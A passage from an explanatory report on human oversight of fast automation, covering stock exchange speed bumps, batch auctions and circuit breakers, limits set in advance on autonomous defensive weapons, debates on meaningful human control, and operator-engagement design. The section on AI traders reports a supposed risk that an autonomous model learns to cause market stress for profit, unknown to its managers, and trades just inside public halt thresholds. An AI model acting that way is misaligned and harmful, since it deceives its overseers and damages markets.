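
An equal delay for every message would change nothing, because the messages would still arrive in the same order. IEX's delay protects investors only because the exchange exempts its own updates to pegged orders, whose prices follow the best price in the wider market. An example with invented times shows the effect:

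1. At time zero, a share's price rises on another exchange. A pegged order to sell on IEX is now too cheap.
2. A fast firm's order to buy reaches IEX after 150 microseconds. IEX itself learns of the new price after 250.
3. Without the delay, the fast firm buys at the old price, 100 microseconds before IEX can correct it.
4. With the delay, the firm's order reaches the market after 500 microseconds. IEX has already raised the price of the pegged order.

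A market maker with an ordinary quote on IEX doesn't get this help, because its cancellation message also goes through the coil. Some exchanges have tried to help market makers by delaying only the orders that would trade against their quotes. The main objection is that this is unfair, because a market maker can withdraw a price that an investor is already trying to accept. The SEC rejected such a proposal from Cboe's EDGA exchange in 2020.

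The SEC approved IEX as an exchange in 2016. NYSE American, a smaller exchange in the New York Stock Exchange group, introduced a delay like IEX's in 2017 and dropped it about two years later. That decision shows the delay did not suit its business, but is weak evidence of whether the delay protected investors. Traders who profit from speed can send their orders to another exchange, so a delay can work as intended and still lose the exchange customers.

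### Batch auctions

The economists Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a more thorough change. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at a single price, instead of processing them one at a time.

In the earlier example, a market maker is offering shares in a fund at $500.01 when news raises their value to $500.05. If the offer is for 100 shares, the first firm to reach it in today's markets gains $4, even if it is only a microsecond ahead.

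In a batch auction, the market maker can cancel its quote at any time before the interval ends, so the fastest firm's lead matters only if the interval ends between that firm's order and the cancellation. The median lead in the London races was 46 microseconds. With an interval of 100,000 microseconds, a lead of that size would matter in about one race in 2,200, and a lead of one microsecond in one race in 100,000.

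Even then, the fastest firm would not collect all the profit. Suppose the market maker fails to cancel, and three firms bid $500.03, $500.04 and $500.05 for the 100 shares. The price at which exactly 100 shares change hands is between $500.04 and $500.05. The highest bidder gets the shares and gains at most $1, while the market maker receives at least $3 more than it had asked for. The firms have to compete on price because being first no longer gives them an advantage.

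Auctions would make investors wait up to a tenth of a second longer, which few would notice. Rival exchanges are a bigger obstacle. If only one exchange switches to auctions and the others keep trading continuously, traders will still race each other on those exchanges, and the auction's prices can go out of date between auctions.

Stock exchanges already use similar auctions at the opening, at the close and after a halt, when prices are most uncertain. In Europe, Cboe also runs very short auctions throughout the day alongside continuous trading. Trading in those auctions grew after EU limits on private trading venues in 2018 led traders to look for alternatives, so the growth is not clear evidence that traders wanted to avoid competing on speed.

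Taiwan's stock exchange used batch auctions for most of the trading day, by the end every five seconds, before switching to continuous trading in March 2020. The decision to drop them suggests that their benefits are not obvious to everyone. The pandemic crash came in the same month, so simple comparisons of trading costs before and after the switch are unreliable. The five-second interval was also 50 times as long as the one in the example, so its length may have caused many of the drawbacks of waiting.

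Neither IEX's delay nor a tenth-of-a-second auction gives a person time to decide anything, because a simple human reaction takes about 600 times as long as the delay and twice as long as the auction. Both designs can still reduce the pressure on firms to become even faster.

### Would the same safeguards contain AI traders?

In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund urged regulators and exchanges to review circuit breakers with AI trading in mind. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, described possible future risks from AI in trading. Firms that rely on similar models might all sell at once. A highly autonomous model might also learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, without its managers intending or knowing this.

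Halts should still contain the first danger, because a circuit breaker responds to the price, whatever caused the fall. But halts help partly because people and firms use the time to reach different views, and some decide to buy. If many firms use similar models, they may all still want to sell after 15 minutes. The halt would then help only if people at those firms could overrule their models, or if other buyers arrived.

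The second danger is harder to stop with halts. The thresholds are public, so a model trained on market data could learn to trade just inside them, or to profit from the rush to trade before a halt, if such a magnet effect exists. A share that falls by 1 per cent a minute never reaches its price band, even if someone is deliberately pushing it down. Detecting that kind of manipulation requires tracking who sent which orders.

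Limits on a firm's orders and total position look more robust, because they hold however clever the program is, as long as the program cannot change them. But they will not stop several firms from each causing a small part of a large problem. The FCA's findings on outside suppliers are also a warning, since a firm that does not understand how a conventional algorithm was built is unlikely to understand an AI model any better.

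### Which safeguards leave a decision to people?

| Safeguard | Time for a person to act during the event | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | 15 minutes, or overnight | Whether to change their orders before trading resumes |
| Price band | 15 seconds, then five minutes if trading pauses | Whether the price reflects real news |
| Limit on orders before they leave | None | The limit, beforehand |
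| Kill switch | Until the losses become unbearable | When to stop |
| Delay or batch auction | None | The design, beforehand |

Halts and kill switches restore some human judgement, though a halt gives everyone in the market time to think, while a kill switch gives time only to a firm that has noticed its problem. The other safeguards replace human decisions with preset rules. Rules are usually better for single orders, because nobody could judge those in time, but relying on them makes reviewing old limits as important as monitoring live trading.

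US regulators are about to rely more on people to oversee overnight share trading, which five exchanges plan to offer from 6 December 2026. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) allows them to start with fixed price bands, generally 20 per cent above and below the evening's prices, and no automatic pauses. The exchange that lists a share may halt trading in it until the overnight session ends if, for example, orders keep arriving outside the band.

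This caution makes sense because few people trade at night, so a five-minute pause might not attract more buyers, while waiting for the morning might. Overnight trading is also still small, at about 0.9 per cent of US share volume, although it grew by 359 per cent in a year, according to Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026).

A large company's $50 share could fall to $40 overnight before any rule blocked a trade, compared with $47.50 for a sudden fall during the day. Between those prices, overnight protection depends on someone at the exchange noticing the fall and deciding that it is a fault, at an hour when there is usually very little activity on the screen. The exchanges intend to study the first months of overnight trading before they propose permanent rules. One of the most useful things to record would be how long their staff take to call each halt.

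## How can people control weapons that act too fast for case-by-case approval?

People can control such weapons by setting limits in advance on what the weapons may fire at, where, for how long and how many times. The weapon then picks its own targets within those limits, much as a trading program buys and sells on its own until it reaches its position limit. How much control this gives people depends on what they could know, when setting the limits, about the situation in which the weapon would fire.

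Once activated, an autonomous weapon attacks whatever its sensors match to a stored description of a target. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) notes that the operator may not know exactly which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. Limits set in advance cannot remove this uncertainty, but they can restrict where and when the weapon may attack, for example to one stretch of sea for a few minutes.

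### A worked example: one ship, twenty minutes

Suppose the ship from the opening example expects cruise missiles from the east, because a surveillance drone has just flown past on that side. Its captain allows automatic fire within these limits:

- Target type: objects faster than 280 m/s and lower than 500 m, on a course that would bring them within 500 m of the ship.
- Area: a 60-degree sector to the east, out to 15 km.
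- Duration: 20 minutes.
- Shots: six interceptors at most.
- Switching: only the captain may turn automatic fire on. When the time or the interceptors run out, the ship goes back to firing only with consent.

| What happens | What the ship does |
|---|---|
| A missile arrives from the east at 300 m/s | Fires |
| An airliner climbs through the sector at 200 m/s | Holds fire, because the airliner is too slow and too high |
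| An attack drone approaches from the east at 50 m/s | Waits for consent, with about 5 minutes before the drone arrives |
| A friendly jet returns from the north | Holds fire, because the jet is outside the sector |
| A friendly jet flies low and fast towards the ship from the east | Fires at the jet |
| Radar interference creates a false missile track in the east | Fires at the false track |
| A missile arrives from the south | Waits for consent |
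| A second attack begins after 25 minutes | Waits for consent |

The limits protect harmless aircraft that are outside the area they cover, or that differ from a missile in something the computer measures correctly. They do not protect a friendly aircraft that flies like a missile. A false track can also meet every condition, because its speed and course are whatever the computer gives it. The cap on interceptors limits the damage, but a single interceptor can kill. In 2003, a Patriot fired at a phantom missile, and the interceptor homed in on a friendly jet with its own seeker and killed the pilot. The captain therefore has to consider where an interceptor might fly as well as where the target appears to be.

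These limits also apply only to the machine. They would not have saved the jet that the cruiser Gettysburg shot down in 2024, because the ship's captain ordered that shot himself.

A rough calculation shows how limits on area and time reduce the number of harmless aircraft at risk. Suppose six such aircraft an hour pass within range, spread evenly around the compass. Allowing automatic fire in all directions for a day would expose 144 of them to a mistake. Allowing it only in a 60-degree sector for 20 minutes would expose, on average, a third of one aircraft (6 × 1/6 × 1/3), which is 432 times fewer.

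But a missile that came at a random time from a random direction would also have only a 1 in 432 chance of falling inside the limits. The limits help the ship only because the captain knows something about when and where an attack is likely. If the drone's visit lets the captain cover 80 per cent of attacks with the same sector and 20 minutes, the limits exclude nearly all harmless traffic but only a fifth of the missiles. The captain contributes that knowledge to the decision before any missile appears.

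The rule for when to switch to automatic fire is the hardest to write. A surprise attack may come before anyone has turned automatic fire on. The ship could make the switch itself when, say, four fast tracks appear at once, but then false tracks could trigger both the switch and the shot. An enemy who learned the threshold could stay below it by attacking with three missiles at a time, or could use decoys to set off the switch. Golden Dome's planned shift towards automation raises the same worry.

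### How much time each rule needs

In the opening example, the operator had about 14 seconds to deal with one fast missile. How the operator uses that time depends on whether control works by consent, veto or limits set in advance.

| Rule | When the person has to judge | Time available in the example | If the person does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | After the system classifies the missile and before the last useful launch | 14 seconds | The ship does not fire |
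| Veto | After the system announces a target and before it fires | 0 to 14 seconds, depending on how long the system waits | The ship fires |
| Advance limits | Before the missile appears | Minutes to months beforehand, none during the attack | The ship fires if the limits allow it |

A veto can give the operator as much time to decide as a consent requirement, but only if the system waits until the last useful moment to fire. Firing earlier may leave time for a second shot if the first one misses, so a designer who wants that option will shorten the wait, perhaps to three or four seconds.

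A three-second veto may not give the operator real control. The operator can press the button in time, but needs a reason to press it. If the operator can't learn anything in three seconds that distinguishes a missile from a friendly jet, the best response is the same every time and could be chosen in advance. In that case, whoever turned on automatic fire made the real decision.

Suppose the system fires 990 times at incoming missiles and 10 times at friendly aircraft. If operators have three seconds to veto each shot, they stop 1 of the 10 mistaken shots but also mistakenly stop 10 of the 990 correct ones. With a minute, they stop 8 mistaken shots and 5 correct ones. These numbers are invented, but they show how a short veto can let ten missiles through for each aircraft it saves.

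Even a three-second veto is useful to an operator who already has a reason to use it. An operator who knows that a friendly helicopter is about to cross the sector can stop the system as soon as it announces a target there. The veto can also prevent a second mistaken shot after a first, as a kill switch in trading can stop further mistaken orders.

### Two accounts of meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the demand that people have enough information, time and authority to direct a weapon and answer for what it does. Two especially influential accounts of it do not require a person to approve every shot.

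In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), a primer for the debate at the United Nations, Horowitz and Scharre proposed three components:

1. People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that the attack is lawful.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and its operators have had the training, so that people can control it effectively.

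Some ships have a defensive gun that fires automatically at fast incoming objects. A captain can meet all three conditions if they turn it on because an attack is likely, know how it recognises targets and have checked where friendly aircraft are. A captain who leaves the same gun on for days near an airport, out of habit, fails the first two conditions, even if the gun, its test results and the crew's training are identical. The primer's standard therefore applies to a weapon together with the way people use it, so nobody can certify the gun alone.

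In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for such control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons in the circumstances. The second, tracing, requires that its acts can be traced to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

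The gun only partly meets the tracking condition. The captain's reason to shoot is that an object is about to hit the ship, and speed and course are good signs of that. Friendly aircrew inside the object would be a strong reason not to shoot, but the gun cannot respond to that reason if the aircraft flies like a missile. In open sea during an attack, almost everything fast and incoming is a missile, so the gun does what the captain has reason to want. It may not do so near a carrier with jets returning. Limits on area and time help by keeping the gun off in places and at times when speed and course are a poor guide to whether the captain has reason to shoot.

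Tracing depends on what someone knew. It succeeds if the captain understands the gun's criteria and the limits set that day. It looked much weaker in the 2003 Patriot case. By Hawley's account, the tactical director whose order released the missile either did not know or had forgotten that his batteries would fire automatically.

The primer does not specify how much information an operator needs. Under the other account, which looks at whether the system responds to human reasons, it can be unclear whose reasons count, as when the captain wants to protect the ship and an air controller wants to protect a returning jet. But both accounts correctly imply that having an operator in the loop is not enough for human control if the operator approves a launch in three seconds with no means of checking it. That operator lacks the information the primer requires and does not make the system any more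 responsive to human reasons.

### Should commanders replace controllers?

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that the idea of control has become too narrow for military use. They say it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them, and they propose meaningful human command instead.

The proposal rests on the distinction between command and control in military doctrine. In Australian doctrine, command involves responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, while control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out orders. Many Western armed forces also say they practise "mission command", in which a leader explains the purpose of an operation, the acceptable risk and the desired result, then trusts subordinates to decide how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues want to extend this relationship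 to autonomous machines, but recognise that some of its principles apply to machines only in certain contexts.

The proposal has some appeal in the case of the ship's captain. Its functions of mission command include establishing rules and constraints and monitoring the situation, which is close to what the captain did in the 20-minute example. It also puts the responsibility on someone senior who acts before the fight starts.

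The criticism of human control applies only to the version that requires a person to approve each step. Horowitz and Scharre did not ask for this, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote their conditions so that they could hold even when a long chain of software separates a person from the result.

Command also depends on abilities that a gun lacks. A human subordinate can ask what an order means, refuse an illegal one and face punishment for a crime. The captain may intend to "protect the ship without endangering our aircraft", but someone has to translate that into a speed, a height and a sector before the gun can act on it. In the worked example, the mistake over the low-flying jet came from that translation.

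Mission command also allows a good subordinate to depart from the plan when the situation changes, if doing so serves the commander's purpose. A captain would not want a missile-defence system to fire at a target just outside its sector because it judged the target worth engaging. More capable machines working far from a headquarters might need that freedom, and the proposal may suit them better, but for defensive fire, "control" describes the aim more accurately.

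### What US policy requires

The Pentagon's policy is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, it aims to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". A lower level of judgment can be appropriate when time is short, so the standard allows a weapon to fire without approval of each shot. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Horowitz, by then a Pentagon official, told reporters the 2023 version kept the human judgment requirement.

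The directive also makes advance limits part of US policy. Weapons must finish an attack within a time and area consistent with what their commanders and operators intended, or else stop or ask for more human input. People must also be able to intervene if a weapon starts to act in unintended ways, according to the summary in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*.

The Pentagon requires senior officials to give most autonomous weapons an extra review before formal development and again before use in the field. It exempts human-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases if they fire at objects, not people, to stop attacks too fast or too numerous for ordinary methods. The requirement for human judgment still applies. In 2023, the Pentagon extended the exemption to supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment. The weapons analyst Zachary Kallenborn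 told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop armed robots. Automatic fire is also harder to justify for uncrewed vehicles, because it protects only a machine but could still kill the crew of a friendly aircraft by mistake.

This policy is due to change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of Washington Post reporting.

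The memorandum does not specify how the requirement for human judgment should change. It defines controllability, for AI systems in general, as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to "take corrective action as needed". An operator's ability to switch off a gun after a mistaken burst would satisfy that definition, but it would be a poor substitute for limits that apply before the gun fires.

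US targeting doctrine is already moving away from human consent. A revision approved in April 2026 envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official responded that a person is "always in the loop" for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true if the doctrine describes the future and the official described the present, or if officials do not count defensive shots as critical decisions.

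### May a supplier set limits too?

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, raised the question of who may set the limits on a weapon. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

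The June memorandum then told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads this as covering AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (*National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI*, 2026).

A practical argument for the Pentagon's position is that a supplier does not see the battle, has no place in the chain of command and might disable something a crew depends on. But a supplier may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and under "any lawful use" the remaining limits come from the law and a directive that the Pentagon is rewriting. Neither argument establishes how much human judgment a particular weapon needs.

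### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict and those that directly target people. It would allow others under restrictions. Since 2021 it has recommended limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which armed forces use them, together with human supervision and the ability to intervene in time. In a May 2025 statement, *Preserving human control over the use of force*, the ICRC's president urged states to begin negotiations.

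Most of these restrictions match the captain's list. A defensive gun that fires only at missiles, in a set sector for a set time, would probably remain legal under the ICRC's proposal. The requirement for timely intervention is harder to meet, because an operator may have no time to stop the first shot.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states. In September 2026, their expert group agreed on a non-binding text. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that the United States had sought flexibility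 on how people exercise that judgment.

People familiar with the closed talks told The Washington Post that American and Russian diplomats got several provisions removed in the final hours, RTVI reports. One would have required a person to check targets chosen by AI before a strike. Others called for such weapons to work predictably and reliably. The State Department and the Russian foreign ministry did not answer the newspaper's questions.

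A rule that a person must check every target would be hard to reconcile with automatic missile defence, so it is reasonable to want an exception. The same reasoning does not apply to planned strikes, where people usually have time to check. Nor does it justify dropping reliability requirements, which matter more when nobody can review the shot.

The convention's review conference began in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended in the early hours of 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The members gave the expert group two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Nearly 100 countries had pushed for binding rules, but opponents included the United States, Russia and Israel. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a proposal (The News International, *UN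 talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026).

The new mandate goes further than the old one, which was to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding its nature, according to a UN agenda. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Before the conference, it had asked for binding rules to be drafted within a year, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). In October, 163 states had backed a call at the UN General Assembly to negotiate an instrument.

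The outcome of the political dispute over autonomous weapons matters little for close-in missile defence, because the main proposals would allow it within limits. The dispute is largely about weapons that search wide areas for people or vehicles to attack, where nobody can assume that almost everything matching the target description is hostile.

### Real control, or responsibility moved elsewhere?

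One argument for setting limits in advance is that people can judge better when they have more time. A captain who sets a sector at noon can ask the air controllers about returning jets, take legal advice and listen to an officer who disagrees, while an operator with 3.5 seconds for each missile cannot. The captain's orders also record who allowed what, which makes it easier to decide afterwards who should answer for a mistake.

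People can sometimes prevent an accident without foreseeing it. Citigroup's hard limits blocked much of its trader's mistaken order, although nobody had imagined that particular mistake. Someone only had to decide beforehand to block orders above a certain size, whatever the reason for them. A cap of six interceptors works the same way and holds even if the computer is wrong about everything else.

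Critics reply that limiting the type of target does require foresight, because someone has to describe the target before seeing it. The loss of the British Tornado in 2003 supports them, because the descending jet met Patriot's broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The people who wrote those criteria could not know which aircraft would fly near which battery years later. The Patriot crew were better placed to identify the jet, but had only about a minute to do it.

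When something goes wrong, it can be unclear who is responsible, because the designers can say that the crew should have set tighter limits and the crew can say that the machine gave them misleading information. The last person to touch the controls often gets the blame. This happened at first to the tactical director in the 2003 case, whom an Army board wanted to reprimand.

Limits also go out of date. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each minute that something makes them wrong, such as a damaged jet taking a short cut home. The chance that they are already wrong is about 5 per cent after 5 minutes, 18 per cent after 20 minutes and 99 per cent after eight hours. This is a reason to grant permissions for short periods, and to have them set by someone who will hear about such events and can withdraw permission at once.

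The critics are therefore right about limits that designers fix years ahead and that nobody on the scene can see or change. They are less persuasive about limits that an informed captain sets for the next few minutes. This is especially true of limits on time and number of shots, which don't depend on how the computer labels a target. But even these limits can become a formality if a captain keeps renewing them without checking the situation. For example, a captain who renews a 20-minute permission five times without asking where the friendly aircraft are has allowed two hours of automatic fire based on one decision.

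## How can the operator's job be designed to keep people engaged?

Operators notice more failures when they regularly do part of the work themselves than when they only watch. Other designs let operators call up a prepared plan, show them why the machine might be wrong, or train them on its failures. Most of these measures take minutes or months to work, so operators have to use them before an attack or a market accident begins.

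### Leaving people part of the work

Intermediate automation permanently divides a task between software and people. In air defence, software might track and label objects while the operator chooses which to engage. The experiments described earlier somewhat support this division, because people recovered worst from failures when the software also chose the action.

A division of work that keeps the operator busy when little is happening can overwhelm them in a mass attack, because choosing a target takes longer than approving one. The operator in the ship example might be able to choose in 14 seconds against one fast missile, but not in 3.5 seconds for each of four.

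Adaptive automation changes how tasks are divided between the operator and the software as conditions change. The software might take over a task when the operator is overloaded, or hand one back when the operator has too little to do. *What to Automate* (2013) uses "adaptable" for systems that let the operator make the change, such as an aircraft's autopilot.

Briefly handing an automated task back to people can improve their attention when the automation resumes. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) ran a flight simulation in three 30-minute sessions. Participants did two tasks by hand while automation checked the engines, and they had to notice when the automation failed. For the first 40 minutes, they caught few of its failures. Some participants then checked the engines themselves for 10 minutes before the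 automation took over again. These participants caught significantly more failures afterwards, whether everyone in their group had got the task back or only those who had been monitoring poorly.

Avril, Cegarra and colleagues found a similar benefit when they measured where people looked. Over 90 minutes, participants spent less and less time looking at a task that perfectly reliable automation was doing for them. Planned periods of manual control made this decline much smaller. Looking away is harmless if the automation never fails, but an operator cannot know in advance whether it will.

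Manual periods take up working time. The 10 minutes in the flight simulation were 11 per cent of the total. *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* set out to test five minutes of manual work after about every 20 minutes of automation, which would take up a fifth of a watch. Each change of control also places demands on the operator, which *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* considers the main problem with switching back and forth over the long term. If an operator needs five seconds to adjust to a new division of work, a switch during a 14-second engagement takes up more than a third of it. A crew should therefore stop switching as soon as an attack seems likely.

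### Adding help when someone is overloaded

The evidence for automation that steps in when a person struggles is harder to interpret. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009), 16 young adults supervised a simulated drone and ground robot in five-minute missions. They also answered radio calls and reported when a symbol moved on a map.

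In some missions, software took over identifying the drone's targets halfway through. In others, it did so only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four map changes. The first two rows of the table are from the second half of the missions.

| | No software help | Help for everyone | Help only after a poor score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
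| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload as participants rated it, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The software clearly helped, but adapting it to each person may not have. Participants scored badly enough to trigger the help in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, and the help arrived at the same point as in the missions where everyone got it. In the harder missions, the help was identical, so the better results in the last column are hard to attribute to adaptation. The experiment also did not measure whether participants noticed mistakes by the target-identification software.

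Four map changes are too few to judge someone's attention reliably. Someone who notices half of all changes on average will notice at most one of four about 31 per cent of the time. An air defence crew on a quiet watch may have no real events to score.

Software that changes the division of work without warning can also confuse the operator. In *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007) warn that this unpredictability may outweigh the benefits of the automation. They prefer to let the operator control these changes, although that gives an already busy operator another decision to make.

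### Calling a play

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, propose that operators delegate to software the way a sports coach calls a play. The coach only has to name the play because the team already knows what each player should do. Similarly, the operator and the software share a model of each task and its steps, so the operator can hand over the whole task or only some steps.

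*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) describes a play called "Overfly target". The software gets an aircraft into the air, flies it to the target and takes pictures. An operator who wants more control can choose the aircraft or set each point on the route. The software can also have a different level of authority for each step, from full freedom to none.

For the ship in the earlier example, a play called "Defend east" might use four of Miller's levels:

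- Concentrate the radar on the east: full authority, with no need to report.
- Send an IFF challenge to approaching aircraft: act and inform the operator.
- Match interceptors to targets: act unless the operator overrides the choice.
- Launch: wait for the operator's approval.

The captain could call this play in a second or two, because the crew would have made most of the decisions when they wrote it. Changing one part, such as leaving out a corridor where a helicopter is flying, might take 10 seconds. Miller warns that an operator who keeps the right to override may not be able to use it in time, and that a late intervention could destabilise the system.

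A play's name also has to describe everything the play does. The 2003 order to bring Patriot launchers to "ready" sounded like preparation but had the effect of an order to fire.

In the main experiments, reported in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005), people supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents in a simulated game of capture the flag. They did best when they could combine plays with manual control, though this slightly increased their workload. In a further experiment, flexible control helped people supervise four robots but not eight.

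Better planning software may raise that limit. In *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) report that operators using plays effectively managed a dozen simulated vehicles defending a base. Their software also allocated vehicles, planned routes and recommended actions, so the two results are not directly comparable. Neither involved deciding within seconds whether a target was a friendly aircraft.

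### Showing why the machine might be wrong

A confidence figure can mislead operators if it gives the software's overall accuracy rather than the reliability of the label they are looking at. In the earlier Patriot example, the software's labels were right 99.99 per cent of the time, but about four of the 13 objects it labelled as missiles were friendly aircraft. An operator looking at a missile symbol needs to know that such symbols are right about 69 per cent of the time in those conditions.

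The software's confidence cannot reveal an error that the software has no way to detect. If radar interference creates a convincing track, the software may report high confidence in it. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) recommends showing people what data the software is using, how it interprets them, and other information that might contradict that interpretation. The paper's example is a self-driving car with mud on its sensors, which may treat a clear road as full of obstacles.

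In joint activity, people and machines both contribute to a task and depend on each other to do it. Several of the paper's 14 guidelines are closely relevant to the shootdowns. One is to show how a reading has changed over time, which the altitude display on the Vincennes did not do. Another is to keep the system's current mode, and what would make it change, always visible, which might have helped the Patriot tactical director in 2003.

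The guidelines draw on 120 articles and comments from 21 practitioners who used drafts to evaluate technologies. This is a reasonable way to make guidance clear and usable, but it does not show that the resulting displays prevent errors. Jalaeian and colleagues say the guidelines still need testing in practice.

Explanations can make people less critical. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on classifying text and answering exam questions. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. An explanation helps an operator catch a mistake if it includes something the operator can check against another source, such as a flight schedule. A list of reasons may only make the machine's answer more persuasive.

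### Asking for a view before giving the machine's

Designers can also make operators commit to an answer before seeing the software's. Someone who has already judged that an aircraft is climbing has a reason to question a label that implies it is diving.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of making people think, using a task about replacing ingredients in meals. People accepted wrong AI advice less often with these designs than with simple explanations, but they still accepted some. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this most, so an organisation that chooses displays by operators' preferences may reject the safer ones.

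In the aircraft-identification experiments by Horowitz, Kahn and Samotin, participants also gave an answer before seeing advice, and some still switched to a wrong one. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice before answering, so the results cannot show how much answering first helped.

A full identification might take the operator five seconds or more, while answering a narrower question, such as "Is it climbing or descending?", might take two. With 3.5 seconds for each missile, even the narrower question would use more than half the available time. If the operator and the software both relied on the same faulty track, the question would only add delay.

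### How forcefully should software intervene?

Jalaeian and colleagues rank interventions from mildest to most forceful: neutral display, highlighting, recommending, interrupting the user, blocking the action and taking control. They advise designers to use the mildest intervention that works, because a forceful but mistaken one can disrupt good decisions. They also say that people must be able to take full control, and cite the Boeing 737 Max as a warning. Its automation repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots' efforts, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

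Citigroup's accident is a good reason not to apply that advice everywhere. The trader could dismiss most of the warnings, while the blocks that nobody on the desk could override stopped more than half of the mistaken order. Wrongly blocking an order usually causes a delay and perhaps a financial loss. A machine that wrongly overrides a pilot, or prevents a ship from firing at a real missile, can kill everyone aboard. Designers can reasonably make limits on order size impossible to override while leaving the final decision on a launch to people.

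### Training on failures and hard cases

Hawley sets out three requirements for using automated weapons prudently. Crews must accept that the system can be wrong and learn from experience when to trust it. They need long, hands-on practice with "tough cases". Developers must keep changing the system as they learn how people use it, which means testing prototypes with expert operators before the design is fixed.

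According to Hawley's 2017 account, the Army has met these requirements only in part. After the 2003 shootdowns, it added similar incidents to Patriot training and taught operators to question the system's labels. But it did not substantially lengthen the training, and routine transfers still moved people on before they became truly proficient. In tests of software upgrades, crews kept making similar mistakes, especially when events departed from the script. This suggests that they had learned particular incidents without becoming much better at handling unfamiliar ones.

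One experiment supports letting trainees see automation fail. For *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the software make mistakes during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could make them. The training reduced complacency but did not remove it. The experiment was small, and its participants had more time to check than a missile crew would.

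Simulators can provide this kind of practice, but Hawley warns that extreme situations, when skilled people matter most, are difficult to simulate. Instructors can at least vary the failures. A crew that always practises with a false missile track may learn to spot that track, so the next exercise might give a friendly jet a broken IFF transponder or leave a real missile unlabelled. Some suspicious tracks should also turn out to be real missiles, or the training could teach people to distrust the machine even when it is right.

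### Planting test cases

People miss targets more often when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did.

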